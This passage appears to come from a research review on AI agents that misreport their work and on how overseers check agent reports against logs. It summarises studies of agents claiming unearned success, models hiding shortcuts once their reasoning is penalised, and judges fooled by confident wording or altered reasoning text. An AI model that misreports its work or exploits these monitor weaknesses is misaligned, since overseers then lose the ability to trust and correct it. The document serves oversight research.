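A reader who saw only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because the quoted passage does not report how often the model took them in the comparison run. This was also a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

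Leaving the reasoning text alone and scoring the final report against the log is safer but still carries some risk. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect checker may teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tool results learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from a judging model rose without any gain in accuracy. TRACER's reward also relies on judgements about whether evidence supports a sentence, so some of its improvement in traceability could come from learning what a judge accepts.

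A reward for avoiding false claims could also make agents too cautious. An agent that marks everything "suspected" will rarely be wrong, but its report will be nearly useless. In one of Yang's cases, an agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places when one of them, a chart button, still lacked it. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent did. It would be better for the agent to report that it added the label in the other six places and that the chart button still lacks it.

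Yang and colleagues propose testing for both faults by giving an evaluator three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should score well for reporting. Under the proposed format, an evaluator could also mark an agent down for calling a conclusion "suspected" when the log contains a successful test of it.

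### Length and effort

Most statements in a report don't need a full entry, and writing one for each would make the report too long to read. Claims about actions, such as "I edited the tax function", need only a link to the log. Claims about outcomes need a full entry, but they made up only 32% of all claims in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. A typical report there contained four claims, so it would need one or two full entries.

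The extra text is short compared with what an agent writes when sorting out a misleading report. In the 188 of Yang's cases with usable records, the agent typically wrote about 5,300 tokens (words or parts of words) dealing with the problem afterwards. If two entries took 300 tokens, they would save text overall if they prevented at least one such episode in every 17 reports. But this rough calculation leaves out extra checks and the reader's time, and nobody knows how many episodes the format would prevent.

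A long form is also easy to fill in carelessly. An agent could write "none found" under "evidence against" every time, much as a clinical template can record a normal abdominal exam that nobody performed. The software should accept "none found" only when the log contains a check that could have found such evidence, and otherwise enter "not looked for".

The report could show one sentence per conclusion and link to the rest of the entry to save the reader time. That sentence has to include the most important gap, since a hurried reader may never open the link. Developers could reserve full entries for conclusions that someone will act on, such as a claim that a repair is ready to release. A guess about which folder to search next can stay in the reasoning text.

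## How should an overseer read the record?

An overseer is the person or model that reviews an agent's work from its record. There is good evidence that overseers need to see the log, and that they catch more false claims when they check the agent's report one claim at a time. Reading the log before the report probably helps too, but nobody appears to have tested that order on agents' work.

### Overseers that believe the agent

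Researchers often use a language model as the overseer and call it a judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether the log supported a claim when simple text matching could not settle it. To test the judge, they labeled 99 of those claims by hand without looking at its verdicts.

| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
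| Unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims (59%) and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones (19%). It agreed with the hand coding on 55 of the 99 claims. With these totals, chance alone would produce agreement on about 45%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement score is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 0.185.

The two error rates apply only to this sample, because the researchers selected claims partly by the judge's verdict. The share of verdicts that hand coding upheld is a safer guide. It was 44% for acceptances (29 of 66) and 79% for rejections (26 of 33), so a rejection deserved much more trust than an acceptance.

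Judges may also respond to an agent's tone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise runs in which an agent falsely reported success. Each judge's score was how often it would rate such a run as more suspicious than a run without a false report. Guessing would score 0.5, and on one set of tasks no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. The judges seemed to rely on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's reasoning text can change a judge's verdict even when the agent's actions and their results stay the same.

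### What an overseer has to see

An overseer who sees only the user's request and the agent's final message cannot detect a mistake that leaves the message unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk to show how easily test scores can hide this problem. In one kind of faulty run, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and the customer receives the same message as if it had checked.

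The test included 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one added fault. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final message unchanged. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge that saw only the request and the message flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of those four faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its discrimination was 0. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When it saw every step but its instructions covered only the message, discrimination was 0.69. An overseer therefore needs both the log and instructions to check each step in it.

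Checking the steps did not replace checking the message, which in some runs included an invented promise to the customer. The step-checking judge flagged one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The faults were also simple and artificial. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges with and without the material that an answer had to follow. In one example, a homeowner's question was how much it typically costs to build another storey on top of a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the mistake once it could read the passages.

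On one collection of texts, giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Other changes to what the judge saw had smaller or mixed effects.

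| What the judge saw | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only the most relevant 11% of the source | It still found 98% as many errors as with the full source |
| The source among ten irrelevant documents | The share of errors it found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer |
| The requirements for the answer | False alarms fell by 3.59 per error-free answer |
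| A correct reference summary beside the original article | It lost 82% of the precision gained from having the article |

These results suggest giving an overseer the task's requirements and the relevant log entries, with record numbers it can cite. The results come mostly from summaries and answers to questions, not agents' logs, so the exact figures may not apply to logs. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance.

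Poorly informed feedback can make work worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that could not see the requirements, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without comments instead raised the share to 87%.

Even a complete log may not be enough for an overseer to catch an agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that overseers often have the same information as the agent, so they may make the same mistakes. It cites an experiment in which agents noticed 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. Jeffries's checkers likewise accepted false answers when a tool's wording supported those answers.

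One remedy is to inspect what the agent left behind. Suppose an agent sends a slide deck to a group, as the user asked. The log looks routine, but the group's membership list includes someone outside the company. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tests whether this kind of inspection finds harm that isn't visible in the log. One judge read the agent's log and final message. Another saw neither but had tools for inspecting the files, browser data and other things the agent might have changed.

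In the tests, both judges reached a verdict on 127 harmful runs. The judge with the log caught 76 of them (60%), the judge with the tools caught 99 (78%), and at least one of them caught 109 (86%). Each found harm that the other missed, such as a replaced payment card that looked like a routine edit in the log. Flagging every run that either judge flags also combines their false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the judges raised 6 and 14 false alarms, so together they would flag between 14 and 20.

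### Checking one claim at a time

An overseer who has the log can check each statement in the report against it. Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that does this with a language model, GPT-6 Astra. The program picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the earlier conversation and tool results, looking for the four kinds of discrepancy the researchers had found in agents' reports. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason.

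The researchers compared it with the same model given a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both versions could consult the same records. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked.

| Result | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on overclaims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on overclaims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on overclaims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
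| F1 on accurate claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were overclaims, and recall is the share of overclaims that the program flagged. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for overclaims and accurate claims. It gives the two groups equal weight, although about four claims in five were accurate. A program that approved every claim would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

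By these scores, FaithDetector missed about 60 of roughly 480 overclaims, while the plain request missed about 190. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code used a "Load more" button instead, which FaithDetector caught and the plain request missed. FaithDetector could also be too strict. In the earlier software installation case, it flagged the claim that the file existed, which the human annotators had accepted without a further check.

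The experiment doesn't show how much the four categories contributed, because FaithDetector also had to return a verdict with evidence for each claim. The researchers warn that their annotations and scoring may share some of FaithDetector's errors. But the categories are also useful to a human overseer, and Yang and colleagues suggest questions based on them.

| Possible discrepancy | Question for the overseer | Where to look |
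|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Which required results has the agent established, and under what conditions? | The task, the tests and anything still unchecked |
| Misreported observation | What number, action or verdict does the record contain? | The full result, including warnings |
| Misattributed evidence | Does this evidence concern the right file and version? | The version tested and the place the agent sent its changes |
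| Faulty explanation | What rules out other explanations? | The code, and tests that separate the possible causes |

Overseers can also make unsupported claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks its own evidence before it reaches a verdict. One model searches the log and the agent's finished work, then submits each claim with the location of the evidence. Ordinary code compares exact values, while a separate model checks claims that need interpretation. That model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning cannot influence it.

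In the paper's main example, an agent has to update a spending report. Sauron finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent retrieved. In a test with 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Other systems did worse even with the full log. Sauron differs from them in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the isolated check helps.

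### Finding decisions the report leaves out

FaithDetector starts from the agent's claims, so it will not find an important decision that the report never mentions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to help a model find such decisions. Ordinary code builds the graph from a transcript:

1. It divides the transcript into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph written by the agent or a tool call with its result, and keeps its original text and position.
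2. It groups these pieces into behaviours, each consisting of a request, the actions that followed and the response.
3. It collects behaviours that belong to the same task, and links tasks where the transcript contains an explicit connection.
4. It lists the behaviours task by task in their original order, marking the latest task as current and the others as history.

A model then reads this arrangement and picks out decisions the user should verify. For example, during a cleanup, an agent might delete saved data the user wanted to keep.

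The researchers tested the graph on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something the agent had decided. Eight models tried to identify the decision and cite evidence for it, using either the original transcript or the graph. The table shows how often they cited at least one correct piece of evidence and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely their descriptions matched the decision.

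| Model | Evidence found: transcript | Evidence found: graph | Decision match: transcript | Decision match: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% | 0.258 | 0.280 |
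| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 0.443 | 0.518 |

All eight models found the evidence more often with the graph. Seven also improved on the other measures, but GPT-5.6 Terra's descriptions matched slightly less well, and the overall quality of its evidence fell from 0.588 to 0.565. A version of the graph for code repositories also improved most results, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got slightly worse at identifying missing requirements and asking about them.

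The graph may be most useful for long transcripts. Averaged across three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 66.7% for the shortest third of transcripts to 42.2% for the longest. The graph raised that share by 10.8 percentage points in the longest third. But even the best models with the graph cited no correct evidence in 39% of sessions, so an overseer should not treat a list of flagged decisions as complete.

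### How people review an agent's steps

Better displays do not necessarily help people find more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find one, and participants noticed only three times.

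The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried one of them out badly.

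For the third study, the researchers linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's detailed steps. New participants then reviewed four answers with this interface and four with the standard one.

| Result | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
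| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface saved time, but a difference of two judgements is too small to show that it improved accuracy. Participants' confidence rose most when they wrongly accepted an answer.

The green ticks beside completed requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. Participants could mistake the agent's claim for an independent check. A safer display would show a tick only when a log entry shows the required result, and mark the rest as claims by the agent.

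### A two-pass review

An overseer could reduce the influence of the agent's account by reading it last. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Read the task. Write down the results the user needs and the checks that would show them.
2. Read the tool calls and results, without the final report or the reasoning text. Write a provisional account with record numbers, including any expected check that is missing. Save it.
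3. Read the agent's report and reasoning text. List the claims that the log does not support and the important events that the report omits.
4. Go back to the evidence for each difference, and inspect the finished work where possible. Correct the provisional account if necessary, but keep the original version.

Suppose the agent fixing the tax bug in the online shop reports, "I corrected the tax function. All tests pass. The bug is fixed." The overseer's comparison might look like this.

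| Agent's report | Overseer's account from the log | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "I corrected the tax function." | The agent edited the tax function (record 5). | The log shows an edit, but not that it was correct |
| "All tests pass." | 48 tests passed (record 6). The agent then edited the checkout page (record 7). | No test covers the current version |
| "The bug is fixed." | No entry contains an order with a discount code. | Nobody has checked the result |
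| No mention | A search for other uses of the discount ended in an error (record 4). | The report omits a failed search |

An overseer who began with the agent's report might look for a test run, find "48 passed, 0 failed" and move on, missing an edit made after that run. Writing the provisional account first means the overseer has already noted the edit when they read the report's claim that the tests pass.

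No published experiment appears to have compared reading the log first with reading the report first. The nearest evidence from people is a shopping study, *First Impressions*, in which Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, in random order. The summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. An agent's report resembles the summary in this experiment, but a product such as a camera is much easier to judge than a long software log.

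Order can affect models too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when two summaries were closely matched, judges tended to choose the one placed next to the article. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes an experiment on whether an agent is less swayed by another agent's conclusion if it answers first. It treats the question as open for agents that act on the conclusion rather than only grade it.

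The study of harmful runs gives some support for separate passes, though it does not show which should come first. Setia and colleagues also tested a judge that had both the log and the inspection tools. In one environment, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the tools, and it missed more harm. It may have relied on the log instead of using the tools to check.

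People who read diagnostic tests were usually more accurate when they had details about the patient, which is a reason not to withhold the agent's report altogether. The report can help an overseer by pointing to the important file or explaining an odd command. The two-pass review keeps that benefit, since the overseer reads the report before reaching a final verdict. In the last step, the overseer returns to the evidence, because overseers may become attached to their own first account and dismiss a good explanation from the agent.

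Separate overseers could carry out the two passes. *ATOBench* (2026), a test of agents that look for security weaknesses, uses a similar division. Two judges review the same material without seeing each other's work and cannot revise their reviews later. Another model checks whether the cited excerpts support a claim, but does not see or assign a score.

The length of real logs limits how much anyone can read. A typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions, which is manageable. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a research project in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents, which produced 89% of the text. One person would need about 650 hours to read it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

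For a run that long, an overseer has to choose which entries to read. The list of required results from the first step can guide the selection, and software can retrieve the entries that bear on each result. A model can read the rest and write the provisional account. The agent's report should not determine which entries the overseer sees on the first pass, because the overseer could then easily miss an event that the report omits. Randomly checking other entries in the log would help show whether the selection leaves out anything important.

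### Notes about what happened and why

An overseer's notes also mix observation and inference, especially when something looks suspicious. Notes on the session where an agent only searched the test files but reported that all tests passed could separate three kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| What the record shows | The report states that all tests pass. The log contains searches of the test files but no test run. |
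| A judgement about the work | The log does not support the claim. The tests might pass or fail. |
| A judgement about intent | Unknown. The agent may have confused its plan with its actions, misread a search result or knowingly made a false claim. |

"The agent lied" would combine all three. Words such as "ignored" and "concealed" also imply intent. An overseer can replace "the agent ignored the warning" with "The warning appears in record 12, and no later command or message refers to it." That sentence leaves open whether the agent noticed the warning.

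Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply this restraint to their own finding about reports that resemble abandoned plans. Training might favour coherent stories, or agents might use the plan as an outline for the summary. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right.

Reasoning text can be evidence about intent. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it has not run the tests and then reports that they passed, the overseer can quote both statements. The contradiction makes an innocent misreading less likely, though written reasoning does not always reflect what drove the agent's answer. Rerunning part of the task and changing one thing is a stronger test. For example, if the false claim disappears when the software adds a "not run" entry to the log, the agent had probably lost track of what it had done.

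Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute helped to develop, makes similar distinctions in its reports on long runs. Some of its programs extract recorded events, such as the number of tokens in a turn. Others use models to label what the agent was doing, and record which model gave each label. Readers can trace any event or label back to the transcript. The researchers warn that several models may agree on a label and still be wrong.

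An overseer also needs to record how far the review went. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends stating what the overseer checked and where, separately from how confident they are. For the tax bug, the note might read: "I read records 1 to 7 in full. I did not place a test order. I am confident that no test covers the current version. I have no view on whether the shop now charges the right tax."
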